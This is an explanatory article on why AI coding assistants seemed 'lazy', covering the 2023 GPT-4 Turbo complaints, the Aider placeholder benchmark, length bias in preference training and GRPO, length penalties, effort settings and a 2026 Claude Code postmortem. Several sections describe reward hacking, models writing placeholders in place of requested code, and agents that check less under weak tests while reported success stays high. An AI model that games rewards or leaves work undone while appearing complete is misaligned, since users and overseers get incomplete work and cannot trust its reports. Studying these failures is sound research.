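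Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, repeated a series of data analyses from July. He wrote that GPT-4 still knew what to do but "keeps telling me to do the work". He called this test anecdotal, and one rerun can't distinguish a change in the model from ordinary variation between answers.

OpenAI replied on 8 December from ChatGPT's X account, in posts that Search Engine Roundtable reproduced. It wrote, "We haven't updated the model since Nov 11th, and this certainly isn't intentional". In a second post, it explained that nobody was suggesting the model had changed itself. It said differences in behaviour can be subtle, and if only some prompts get worse, customers and employees may take a long time to notice.

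This denial rules out only a model update after 11 November. The complaints in Digital Trends date from about 17 days later, which is roughly how long users would have needed to compare their experiences if the 11 November version was worse on some prompts. The denial also doesn't cover the instructions and software around the model, which affect ChatGPT's behaviour too.

OpenAI suggested how a new version could get worse without anyone intending it. In another post, quoted by the trade publication CIO Dive, it wrote that training chat models "is not a clean industrial process" and that training runs on the same data can produce models with noticeably different writing styles and refusal behavior.

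On 25 January 2024, OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) announced a new preview of GPT-4 Turbo, called gpt-4-0125-preview. OpenAI described it as more thorough at tasks like code generation and "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'", but gave no measurements. On 4 February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that after a software update GPT-4 "should now be much less lazy", as reported by Nagpaul (2024), in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT 'should now be much less lazy!'*

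### The winter break hypothesis

One popular explanation was that GPT-4 had learned to do less work around the holidays. Developers often put the current date in a model's system prompt, the instructions it receives before the user's message. If people write less thorough text in December, a model trained on that text might write less when its prompt contains a December date.

Rob Lynch, who worked on products at a legal data company, tested this by sending GPT-4 Turbo the same coding request with a system prompt that gave the date as either May or December. In a post that Willison quotes on a software blog, Lynch reported 477 answers for each month, with a mean length of 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, presumably in characters. A t-test, which compares two averages, gave a p-value below 2.28 × 10⁻⁷, meaning that a gap this large would almost never arise by chance if the two dates had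 the same effect.

The gap is statistically clear but small, at 4.9% of the May average. Judging from the p-value and sample size, it is about a third of a standard deviation. If the lengths followed a bell curve, a random May answer would be longer than a random December one only about 59% of the time. A 5% difference in average length is a poor explanation for a table that stops after three lines. Besides, the complaints had already started in November.

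Others had trouble reproducing the result. *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (van der Watt, 2023) reports that Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, objected that the lengths weren't normally distributed, and found no significant difference with a test that doesn't assume normality. The objection to the t-test is fairly weak, because the average of 477 answers is almost normally distributed even when individual lengths are not. The null result matters more, but how much depends on the number of answers Arawjo compared, which van der Watt doesn't give. A replication would need roughly 140 answers for each month to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap the size of Lynch's.

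Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told CIO Dive that the gap was small and "could well just be due to chance". A p-value that low makes chance variation between answers unlikely, but Lynch used only one request, so the gap could be a quirk of how that request interacted with those two dates.

Later work makes this more plausible. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) changed only the date in the system prompts of six open models, with randomness turned off. Switching from one date to another between 2024 and 2026 changed the length of an answer by 5% to 27% on average, depending on the model. Lynch's 5% is therefore about what any change of date might produce on a single request, whatever the season.

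*Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with dates throughout 2024. Accuracy changed with the date but didn't consistently rise or fall over the year, and the median correlation between date and accuracy was 0.02. A date that helped one model was no more likely than chance to help another. The study measured accuracy, not length, so it doesn't directly refute the winter break hypothesis. A proper test would have given GPT-4 Turbo many different requests with many dates from each season, which neither Lynch's experiment nor these later studies did.

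### The drift study

Several news reports connected the complaints to a study from the previous summer, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Both versions of GPT-4 predate GPT-4 Turbo, so the study can't explain what happened in November. It does show how much a model's behaviour can change between versions with the same name.

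| GPT-4 result | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Average length of those answers | 638 characters | 4 characters |
| Opinion questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Code that ran and passed its tests as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Code that passed once non-code text was removed | 52% | 70% |

The prime number result is the closest to what users later called laziness. The prompt asked GPT-4 to think step by step. The March version wrote out its reasoning, but the June version usually gave only an answer, which was almost always that the number was not prime. When Chen and colleagues removed that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. Most of the gap on the original prompt therefore came from the June version skipping the reasoning.

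In the coding test, the June version of GPT-4 added formatting marks around its code, which made the code fail when the testing site tried to run it. Once this extra text was removed, more of the June code passed. The June responses were about 20% longer than before, so this test gives no evidence that GPT-4 had begun leaving code out.

The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the first version of the study tested only prime numbers. Press reports that accuracy had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4% were based on that version. The essay tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime", while the June version nearly always guessed "composite". If the correct answer to every question on a test is "yes", a model can look excellent or hopeless depending on which answer it tends to guess.

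The figures in the table come from a revised version of the study that used equal numbers of primes and composites. Together with the earlier figures, they imply that the March version identified about 70% of the composites, so it wasn't guessing "prime" every time. The essay used only composites with no factor below 30, which are harder to identify and probably account for much of the disagreement.

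The essay's main argument is that a model can change its behaviour without losing capability. Most capabilities come from a model's initial training, which is too expensive to repeat, while regular fine-tuning can change which of them it uses in response to a given prompt. Mollick's impression that GPT-4 still knew what to do fits this. However, the essay acknowledges that this is little comfort to users whose usual prompts no longer bring out a capability.

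### Measuring placeholder code

Placeholder code was easier to measure than most of the other complaints. *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* reports results from a benchmark built to measure it for Aider, a tool that applies a model's edits to code files. On Aider's older benchmark of 133 mostly short exercises, GPT-4 Turbo had been lazy on only two or three, the ones with the most code.

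The new benchmark has 89 tasks from nine popular Python projects. In each task, the model must take one method out of a class in a large file and make it a separate function with the same name. Aider chose methods that can move without changes, so the job is close to cut and paste, but the model has to write a lot of code. GPT-4 Turbo often wrote something like "include original method body" where the code should have been.

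An automatic test checks that the file is still valid Python, that the new function is about as large as the old method, and that the class has shrunk by about the same amount. It measures size by counting elements of the program's structure. Comments don't count, so a function containing only a placeholder comment fails. The test doesn't check whether the program still works.

Aider compared two formats for the model's edits. In the older one, called search/replace, the model quotes a block of existing code and then writes its replacement. The other, the unified diff, is the standard format programmers use to show changes. It marks each removed line with a minus sign and each added line with a plus sign.

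| Model and measure | Search/replace | Unified diff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, tasks passed | 20% | 61% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, tasks with lazy comments | 12 of 89 | 4 of 89 |
| June 2023 GPT-4, tasks passed | 26% | 59% |

The same model did three times as well with a different output format, so it was capable of much more than the baseline score suggested. But fewer placeholders can explain at most a third of the gain, because the rise from 20% to 61% means about 36 more tasks passed, and only 12 tasks had lazy comments at baseline. The other failures must have had different causes, such as edits that the software couldn't apply correctly. The counts of lazy comments, 12 at baseline and 4 with the new format, are also small. If the two runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time.

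The older GPT-4 was at a disadvantage because 28% of the files were too large for its context window. Of the tasks that fit, it passed about 36% with search/replace and 82% with diffs. GPT-4 Turbo passed 20% and 61% on the full set. This gives some support to users who preferred the older model, although the smaller files were probably easier.

Aider suggests that diffs help because a program usually reads them. A person can understand a placeholder such as "rest of the function goes here", but a program applying a diff cannot. Asking for a diff may therefore lead the model to imitate text in which people write every line in full. This is plausible, but Aider didn't test it separately. A separate test could have kept the format the same and varied only whether the prompt said a person or a program would read the result.

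Other features of the new format also mattered. Aider prompted GPT-4 to rewrite whole blocks of code rather than individual lines, and without that instruction editing errors rose by 30% to 50%. The format left out line numbers, which GPT-4 handled badly. Aider could also apply slightly faulty diffs, and turning this tolerance off multiplied editing errors by nine on the older exercises.

Aider also tested the emotional appeals that users were recommending at the time, using a prompt in which the user was blind, had no hands, would tip $2,000 and was traumatised by truncated code. Scores fell in both formats. According to CIO Dive, one user had reported longer answers after offering a tip, but a longer answer can still contain placeholders instead of code.

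OpenAI's January model seems not to have fixed the problem on these tasks. A post on the forum of the code editor Cursor says, without giving figures, that Aider's follow-up found the new model lazier than the one it replaced. The finding doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI, since a model could be more thorough on ordinary requests and still do worse on tasks chosen to provoke placeholders.

### Unfinished code in training data

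Models learn to write code partly from human programmers, who often leave notes about unfinished work. In 2026, the blogger yunjeongiya, writing with help from Claude, collected research on comments such as "TODO" and "fix this later". By that account, Potdar and Shihab examined more than 100,000 comments from four large software projects in 2014 and found admissions of unfinished or temporary work in 2.4% to 31% of files. Experienced developers wrote more of these comments than others, and time pressure made no measurable difference. A later study of five projects found that the median such comment lasted between 18 and 172 days, and that 20% to 50% of removals were accidental, because the surrounding code had been deleted.

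Training on such code would give a model many examples of files with notes about missing work, which could explain why it writes placeholders. This explains the placeholders in Aider's tasks less well, because a human "TODO" usually marks code that nobody has written yet, whereas GPT-4 Turbo was leaving out code that was already in the file it was given. Those placeholders may be closer to forum answers in which programmers show the lines that changed and write "..." for the rest.

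Training data also can't explain the timing by itself. Earlier versions of GPT-4 had presumably learned from much the same kind of code, and users complained less about placeholders. Something would have had to make the new version more likely to reproduce placeholder comments. To measure how much these comments in the training data contribute, researchers could train two models that differ only in whether their data includes them. None of the research yunjeongiya cites does this.

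### The causes that remain open

The most likely main cause is an unintended change in the November model. This fits the dates, OpenAI's remarks about unpredictable training runs and, more loosely, Aider's comparison with the June version. OpenAI said that it tests new models on standard measures and on live users before release, but these tests could easily miss a fault that affects only a few kinds of prompt. The evidence is still circumstantial, because neither OpenAI nor anyone else published a large comparison of ChatGPT's responses to the same requests before and after the change.

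A change in ChatGPT's hidden instructions or in how OpenAI ran the model is harder to assess as a cause. Mollick suggested that an overloaded system or a new prompt might be responsible, and noted that the mobile app already used a prompt that produced shorter answers. Either could have changed ChatGPT's behaviour without an update to the model, and users could not check.

A more recent case shows that this kind of change can happen unnoticed. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes daily tests of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in September. Sonnet usually gave January 2026 as its knowledge cutoff, but on six days it gave the end of August. On those days its comments averaged 82.5 characters instead of 71, and its ratings also changed. The paper infers that Anthropic was probably running a different model or configuration under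 the same name. Comment length also varied on other days, so the reported cutoff was the more useful sign of a change.

Many users suspected that OpenAI was saving money. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* cited an estimate that ChatGPT cost nearly $700,000 a day to run, and pointed out that shorter answers would reduce that cost. The saving is smaller than it looks, because a user who gets three lines of a table will usually ask for the rest. The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* mentioned a related theory that OpenAI had compressed GPT-4 Turbo to make it cheaper, and that the model had lost some of its coding ability as a result. OpenAI denied that the laziness was intentional, which leaves open whether it was a side effect of cutting costs. No published test addresses either theory.

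Users may also have become more demanding. When people complained about GPT-4 in the summer of 2023, Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice president, suggested that heavy users notice faults they had previously missed. This probably explains some of the complaints, and publicity would have prompted more. But neither explains why Dobos couldn't remove the placeholders, or why 12 of Aider's 89 tasks contained them. A sample of old conversations, scored by people who didn't know the dates, would have helped to distinguish a change in the model from a change in its users. The question remains unresolved, whereas the complaints about Anthropic's Claude Code in 2026 turned out to have identifiable causes.

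### Placeholders in current models

There is much less published evidence about placeholders in current coding models, and Aider's figures from 2023 don't apply to them. Many agents now edit files directly and then run the program, so a missing function body is more likely to cause an error that the agent can see.

The incomplete work that remains may look more like postponement. In a post, yunjeongiya, who runs 16 Claude Code sessions in parallel, complains that agents say part of a task "can be handled in the next PR" (pull request, a later batch of changes). This is one programmer's experience, with no count of how often it happens. The same post cites a study of about 300,000 AI-written code changes in 6,299 projects, in which 15% to 29% of the changes introduced at least one quality problem, depending on the tool. "Quality problem" is a much broader category than missing code, so the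 study doesn't show how many of those changes contained placeholders.

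## How training sets the length of answers

Experiments have mostly found that training from human feedback makes answers longer, although Ma and Liu suggested that it had taught the models in their study to be brief. Reinforcement learning on maths and coding problems also lengthens models' reasoning, and developers have responded with length penalties, which reduce the training reward for longer outputs. These penalties can remove work as well as repetition.

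### Preference training favours longer answers

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the gain from preference training came from length. They took 7-billion-parameter Llama models that others had fine-tuned on example answers and trained them further against a reward model, using three datasets: WebGPT (long answers to questions, judged by people), Stack (technical answers ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (conversations with machine-generated preferences). They then grouped the answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin, so that length could hardly affect the comparison.

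| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain that remained at equal length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate against the starting model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate when the reward was length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Nearly all the gain on WebGPT came from longer answers. The last row comes from a separate experiment in which Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a reward for answers close to a target length. Simulated judges rated the results about as highly as those of ordinary preference training.

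These judges may favour long answers, but that doesn't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the model trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons. The longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens but won 48%, so training for length must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged repetition, so the model had to add description instead.

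They traced most of the bias to the reward models, which had learned a strong preference for length from data that favored longer answers only slightly. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward didn't solve the problem. On two datasets, the reward failed to rise. On RLCD, the answers shrank from 94 tokens to 72 but won only 44% of comparisons with answers from ordinary preference training.

Automatic benchmarks had a similar bias. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. The baseline scores 50% against itself by definition. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) reported in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that its score rose to 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible and fell to 22.9% when it was told to be concise.

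To correct for this, Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length between the two answers. They then set the length difference to zero, which estimates how often the model would win if the answers were equally long. The corrected scores for the same two prompts were 51.6% and 41.9%. The correction also brought the benchmark's ranking of models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers. The correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

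The correction could have rewarded incomplete work. A developer could have cut a model's weak answers short, and the regression would have attributed their losses to length. Dubois and colleagues limited the size of the length term to prevent this.

In their data, the November 2023 version of GPT-4, which users called lazy, wrote answers about 80% longer on average than the June version. A model can therefore write more overall and still leave placeholders in code.

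Length bias persists. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the developer wanted). It also reports that models trained to score individual reasoning steps give longer steps higher scores even when the logic is the same. This bias makes a two-line answer less likely, but it does little to make a long answer complete, since a long report can still have placeholders under 15 of its 40 headings.

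### The length bias in GRPO

DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and the model's responses grew steadily longer during training. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed that part of this growth could come from GRPO's formula. Many researchers had taken the growth as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work.

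GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and scores them, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each answer then gets an "advantage":

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

R_i is the score of answer i, and mean(R) and std(R) are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in its group. Training makes the tokens of an answer more probable if A_i is positive and less probable if it is negative. Leaving out a safeguard that limits the size of each update, GRPO maximises

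J = (1/G) Σ_i (1/|o_i|) Σ_t A_i · ρ_i,t

G is the number of answers in the group, |o_i| is the number of tokens in answer i, and ρ_i,t is the new model's probability for token t of that answer divided by the old model's.

The bias comes from dividing by |o_i|, the answer's length in tokens. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, and one has 500 tokens and the other 5,000. Each token gets a weight of −0.002 in the short answer and −0.0002 in the long one, so longer wrong answers are penalized less per token. Among correct answers, shorter ones get a larger boost per token.

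Liu and colleagues' corrected version of GRPO, called Dr. GRPO, drops the division by |o_i|. It also drops the division by std(R), which gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. In their test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Dr. GRPO maintained accuracy, stopped answers from getting longer after the reward levelled off, and made wrong answers much shorter on five maths benchmarks. They show the reductions in length in graphs and give no overall percentage. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with their full recipe scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, a maths competition, but that figure doesn't isolate the effect of the correction.

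*RL in Name Only?* (2025) describes the same length bias. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO, an older training method, and found the bias in all of them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends Dr. GRPO when responses get longer but accuracy doesn't improve.

The boost for short correct answers may matter more for incomplete work. An attempt that skips a requirement the tests don't cover will often be shorter than a complete one and still count as correct. GRPO would then give its tokens a larger boost. Liu and colleagues didn't test this, because their maths problems each had one final answer to check.

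### Formulas for length penalties

*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes the simplest length penalty. A correct answer scores 1 − γL, where L is the length and γ is a small constant, and a wrong answer scores 0. Developers have also used more complex penalties.

Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, compare each answer with others to the same question:

λ_i = 0.5 − (len_i − len_min) / (len_max − len_min)

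Here len_i is the length of answer i, and len_min and len_max are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. A correct answer gets λ_i, which ranges from +0.5 for the shortest answer to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong answer gets λ_i if λ_i is negative and zero otherwise, so it is never rewarded for being short. Kimi Team multiply the result by a weight and add it to the ordinary reward. Because the penalty slowed early training, they began without it and added it later.

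Their short-answer model scored 60.8% on AIME 2024 with an average of 3,272 tokens, compared with 77.5% for their full reasoning model. A version that gave even shorter answers scored 88.2% on MATH500, an easier set of problems, compared with 96.2% for the full model. One drawback of the formula is that it has no natural stopping point, because the shortest correct answer in the group gets the full bonus however short the answers become.

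Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, instead put a target in the prompt, such as "Think for 1,000 tokens", and reward the model for meeting it:

r = C − α·|n_target − n|

C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, n is the actual length, n_target is the requested length, and α is 0.0003. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens in either direction costs 0.3, so this reward also discourages stopping early. A second version treats the target as a maximum:

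r = C · clip(α·(n_target − n) + 0.5, 0, 1)

The clip function keeps the value between 0 and 1. A correct answer scores 0.5 if it is exactly the maximum length, 1 if it is at least 1,667 tokens shorter, and 0, the same as a wrong answer, if it is at least 1,667 tokens longer.

Their 1.5-billion-parameter exact-length model scored about one percentage point lower than the same model trained without length control. The maximum-length model matched the uncontrolled one, often with up to half as many tokens as the exact-length version. On four maths benchmarks it averaged 47.8% with 816 tokens, while the much larger GPT-4o averaged 45.6% with 840. Commercial developers have also adopted the method. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training on both the exact-length and maximum-length rewards, with budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

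A fixed length penalty is hard to set because a value that suits a model early in training may not suit it later. In *LEASH*, Li, Ma and colleagues treat length as a constraint and adjust the penalty during training.

### When another check stops paying

Suppose an agent has to repair a rounding error in the billing system's invoice code. Its first attempt is right 60% of the time. Each check uses 2,000 tokens and halves the chance that an error remains. The reward is

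reward = S − c·L

where S is 1 if the grader accepts the repair and 0 if it doesn't, L is the number of tokens spent on checks, and c is the penalty per token, here 0.00002. Each check therefore costs 0.04. Suppose first that the grader catches every error.

| Checks | Chance of a correct repair | Penalty | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.04 | 0.760 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.08 | 0.820 |
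| 3 | 95% | 0.12 | 0.830 |
| 4 | 97.5% | 0.16 | 0.815 |

The third check adds 0.05 to the chance of success and incurs a length penalty of 0.04, so it raises the expected reward. The fourth adds only 0.025, which is less than the penalty, so training would favour an agent that stops after three. In general, a step raises the expected reward if it increases the chance of success by more than c times its length. A developer who sets c at 0.00002 has implicitly decided that saving 2,000 tokens is worth losing four percentage points of success. That penalty may be far too high if a wrong repair means sending thousands of customers the wrong bill.

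Now suppose the grader is a set of tests that misses some errors and gives full marks to repairs that contain them. If the tests catch a share v of the errors, each check adds only v times as much to the reward but still subtracts 0.04.

| Errors the tests catch | Checks with the highest reward | Success rate according to the tests | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 95% | 95% |
| 50% | 2 | 95% | 90% |
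| 25% | 1 | 95% | 80% |
| None | 0 | 100% | 60% |

As the tests get weaker, the agent checks less and makes more mistakes, but the success rate the developer sees never falls. In this model, halving the share of errors that the tests catch reduces checking as much as doubling the penalty. Without a penalty, if the tests caught no errors, the agent would neither gain nor lose by checking.

A penalty can also be too large when the grader catches every mistake. At 0.00012 per token, the penalty for each check would be 0.24, more than the 0.20 that the first check adds to the chance of success. Training would then favour an agent that never checks and is right only 60% of the time.

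*Beyond Token Length* (2025) warns that penalising tokens can lead a model to drop its reasoning altogether late in training. Reasoning also disappeared in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), where a model had to predict which of two research ideas would do better, and the grader scored only the final label and its format. Late in training, the output shrank to nine tokens with no reasoning, and the reward returned to roughly its earlier level. The paper calls this reward hacking. But if the predictions were as good as before, the reasoning had probably not been helping much, and the main loss was the explanation.

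### Penalties for agents

A penalty on every run can also teach an agent to give up. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of fixing a hard bug if it uses 10,000 tokens. With a reward of 1 for a fix and a penalty of 0.00002 per token, the average reward for trying is −0.15 (0.05 − 0.20), while the reward for stopping immediately is 0.

*FrogNano* (2026), which describes a small coding agent, avoids this by penalising length only in successful runs. A successful run of n tokens scores 1 if n is within an allowance of N tokens, and 1 − α·ln(n/N) if it is longer, where α sets the strength of the penalty. A failed run gets no credit for being short. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of length beyond the allowance lowers the score by the same amount.

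*Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) penalises long individual turns, with a maximum penalty for turns over 2,048 tokens and a cap on the total. An agent trained this way could still read 40 files in 40 short turns, but it would be penalised for long reasoning about any one of them.

Another option is to penalise unnecessary actions. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) gives each task a budget 50% larger than the number of tool calls in a reference solution and penalises only calls beyond it. A separate coverage score falls if the agent leaves out necessary calls. In the review of 40 files, if the reference solution makes one call per file, the agent could make 60 calls without penalty but would lose points for skipping a file.

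*ASTRA* (2026) shows why a reward needs to measure both how many sub-tasks an agent solves and what share of its tool calls are useful. When the reward measured only solved sub-tasks, the agent made more and more tool calls until training collapsed. When it measured only the share of useful calls, the agent made far fewer calls. Combining the two measures avoided both problems.

### Redundant text and missing work

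An answer's length doesn't show whether a length penalty has removed padding or work. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) points out that a short output may be concise because the request was easy or may be a guess, while a long one may be repetitive or contain a necessary step.

*Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026) directly tested whether removing part of the reasoning makes answers worse on arithmetic, commonsense and science questions. It cut 31% to 53% of the tokens with little change in accuracy, and control experiments ruled out that any simple pruning would have worked as well. Much of the reasoning text on these benchmarks is therefore redundant.

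The effect on accuracy depends on which text is cut, though. In *Selective Latent Thinking*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced stretches of a model's written reasoning with compressed internal representations. Accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 54.7% to 17.3% when they chose the stretches arbitrarily, but only to 51.8% when they used the same compression method and left the numbers as text.

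*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar idea during training. It credits a step only if it makes the correct answer more probable than any earlier step did, and directs the penalty at steps that contribute little. This measure undervalues a check that confirms a correct result, although the same check might have caught an error on another problem.

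Counting words such as "wait" is a weaker way to measure checking. Aggarwal and Welleck found that words associated with self-correction and verification were about twice as frequent in 4,096-token outputs as in 512-token ones, suggesting that tight budgets cut checking more than other text. But *Know When to Stop* (2026) found more recalculation and self-contradiction in wrong answers than in correct answers of the same length, so some of what looks like checking is the model repeating work without making progress. *JudgeRLVR* (2026) trained a model to judge solutions before training it to write them, after which the model backtracked less and balanced accuracy and length better.

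The prompt also affects how much a model checks its work. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) restarted a model from the same nearly finished reasoning, with and without 16,000 extra tokens in the prompt. With the extra text, the model finished reasoning immediately 46% of the time instead of 21%, and wrote "wait" about half as often. Comparisons of how much a model checks its work before and after a penalty therefore need to use the same prompts.

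Measuring only accuracy on maths problems can also miss losses on other tasks. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) took models trained with L1's exact-length reward and tested them on other tasks. The table gives percentages before and after that training.

| Model | Recognises unanswerable questions | Responds safely to harmful requests | Accuracy across 29 languages |
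|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | 51.0 → 34.6 | 21.5 → 20.3 | 26.2 → 25.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 60.2 → 56.4 | 30.5 → 29.0 | 35.5 → 39.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.8 → 79.0 | 68.8 → 58.8 | 65.9 → 68.2 |

Recognising unanswerable questions is the closest of these to thoroughness, because the model has to notice that the text it was given doesn't contain the answer. The smallest model got much worse at this, while the largest improved slightly. Telling the smallest model to be concise lowered its score only to 48.8%, so effects of the training other than shorter reasoning may explain most of the drop.

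Most of these studies use questions with a single answer, where a skipped step matters only if it changes the result. In a code review, each file can contain its own defects, so an agent that skips a file misses any defects in it. To test a length penalty on such work, researchers could plant known defects in all 40 files and compare agents trained with and without the penalty. If the penalised agent wrote less but found as many defects, the penalty would have shortened the review without making it less thorough.

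## Reasoning budgets, effort settings and cost

Length penalties in training affect how much a model reasons by default. Once the model is in use, a user, a product's developer or the model itself can change how much it reasons for each request. A low setting can make an agent skip files or tests, and a user who didn't choose the setting may think the agent is just lazy. This happened to many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in early 2026.

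### Ways to allocate effort

The simplest control is a fixed thinking budget, which caps the number of tokens a model may use for reasoning. Developers can still set one for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model. But they have to choose the number before they know how hard the problem is. A budget of 10,000 tokens may be far too much for renaming a variable and too little for finding a rounding error.

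Most current models have named effort levels instead, such as low, medium and high. Anthropic's documentation page *Effort* describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort, a model still does some reasoning on hard problems, but less than it would at high effort.

On Claude models, the setting also affects actions. At lower levels, Claude tends to make fewer tool calls, combine several operations into one and confirm briefly that it has finished. Since an agent opens files by calling tools, effort can affect how much of a folder it reads as well as how long it reasons about each file. Anthropic warns that effort barely changes the length of the visible reply on Claude Fable 5.2, and that lowering it doesn't reliably shorten the reply on Opus 5. A low-effort review of 40 files could therefore look as substantial as a high-effort one.

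With adaptive thinking, the model decides when to reason and for how long. Adaptive thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, where the effort level makes reasoning more or less likely. Instructions in the system prompt can also change how readily the model reasons, according to Anthropic. Even at high effort, Claude may skip reasoning on a step that only processes a tool's output. This saves tokens when the output is a routine confirmation, but in a code review the output may be a file that contains a defect. The model has to estimate how much reasoning a file needs before reasoning about it, so it may miss a subtle error in a file that looks simple.

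Routing sends different requests to different models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, a router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. The router failed for part of the first day, and Sam Altman said this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Agents can also route parts of a task. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, users on Reddit found that Claude Code was passing work to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that this was visible only in the detailed logs.

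### Current settings and prices

Claude's main models have five effort levels: low, medium, high, xhigh (extra high) and max. OpenAI uses the same five names and adds "none" and "minimal" for some models. It also has a separate "pro" mode, which does more work at any level. The table lists defaults and prices, in dollars per million tokens, for both companies' models. The Claude figures come from *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic's page comparing its models.

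| Model | Input | Output | Default effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 | 40 | High |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 20 | Medium |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | 10 | High |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | from 0.10 | from 0.50 | Medium |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 50 | Medium |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 | 10 | Medium |

GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026, costs the same as Claude Fable 5.2. Google's Gemini 4 Neon has four thinking levels (Levytam, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon for Faster Coding and Analysis*). In October, Google replaced the Gemini app's "Extended Thinking" option with a choice of low, medium and high (GadgetBond, 2026, *Google rolls out three new thinking levels to Gemini*). Google's *Gemini Developer API pricing* lists Neon at $3 for input and $15 for output, and the more capable Gemini 4 Carbon at $4 and $20. Developers pay half if they can wait for a batch job and 80% more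 if they want priority.

All three companies charge for reasoning tokens at the output rate. The price per token normally stays the same at every effort level, so higher effort costs more only because the model uses more tokens.

The same effort level can mean different things on different models. Anthropic considers Sonnet 5 at medium comparable to Sonnet 4.6 at high, and it advises developers to test the levels again whenever they change models. The default level also varies, so a developer who moves from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without specifying one goes from high to medium.

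### The Claude Code postmortem

In April 2026, after weeks of complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes in the product. The underlying models had not changed, and developers who used them directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

| Change | In effect | Purpose | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
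| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits and lower token use | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn, through a bug | 26 March to 10 April | Faster resumption of idle sessions | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Less verbose output | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort level to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned so long at high effort that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and a selector to show users they could raise the level, but most stayed on medium. It later called the change "the wrong tradeoff" and set the default to xhigh for Opus 4.7 and high for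 other models.

The bug came from an attempt to make idle sessions cheaper to resume. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation as a record of why each edit was made. It also caches the conversation, which makes the next request cheaper and faster. After an hour of inactivity the cache would have expired anyway, so Anthropic decided to delete old reasoning once at that point and send less text. Instead, the software deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session.

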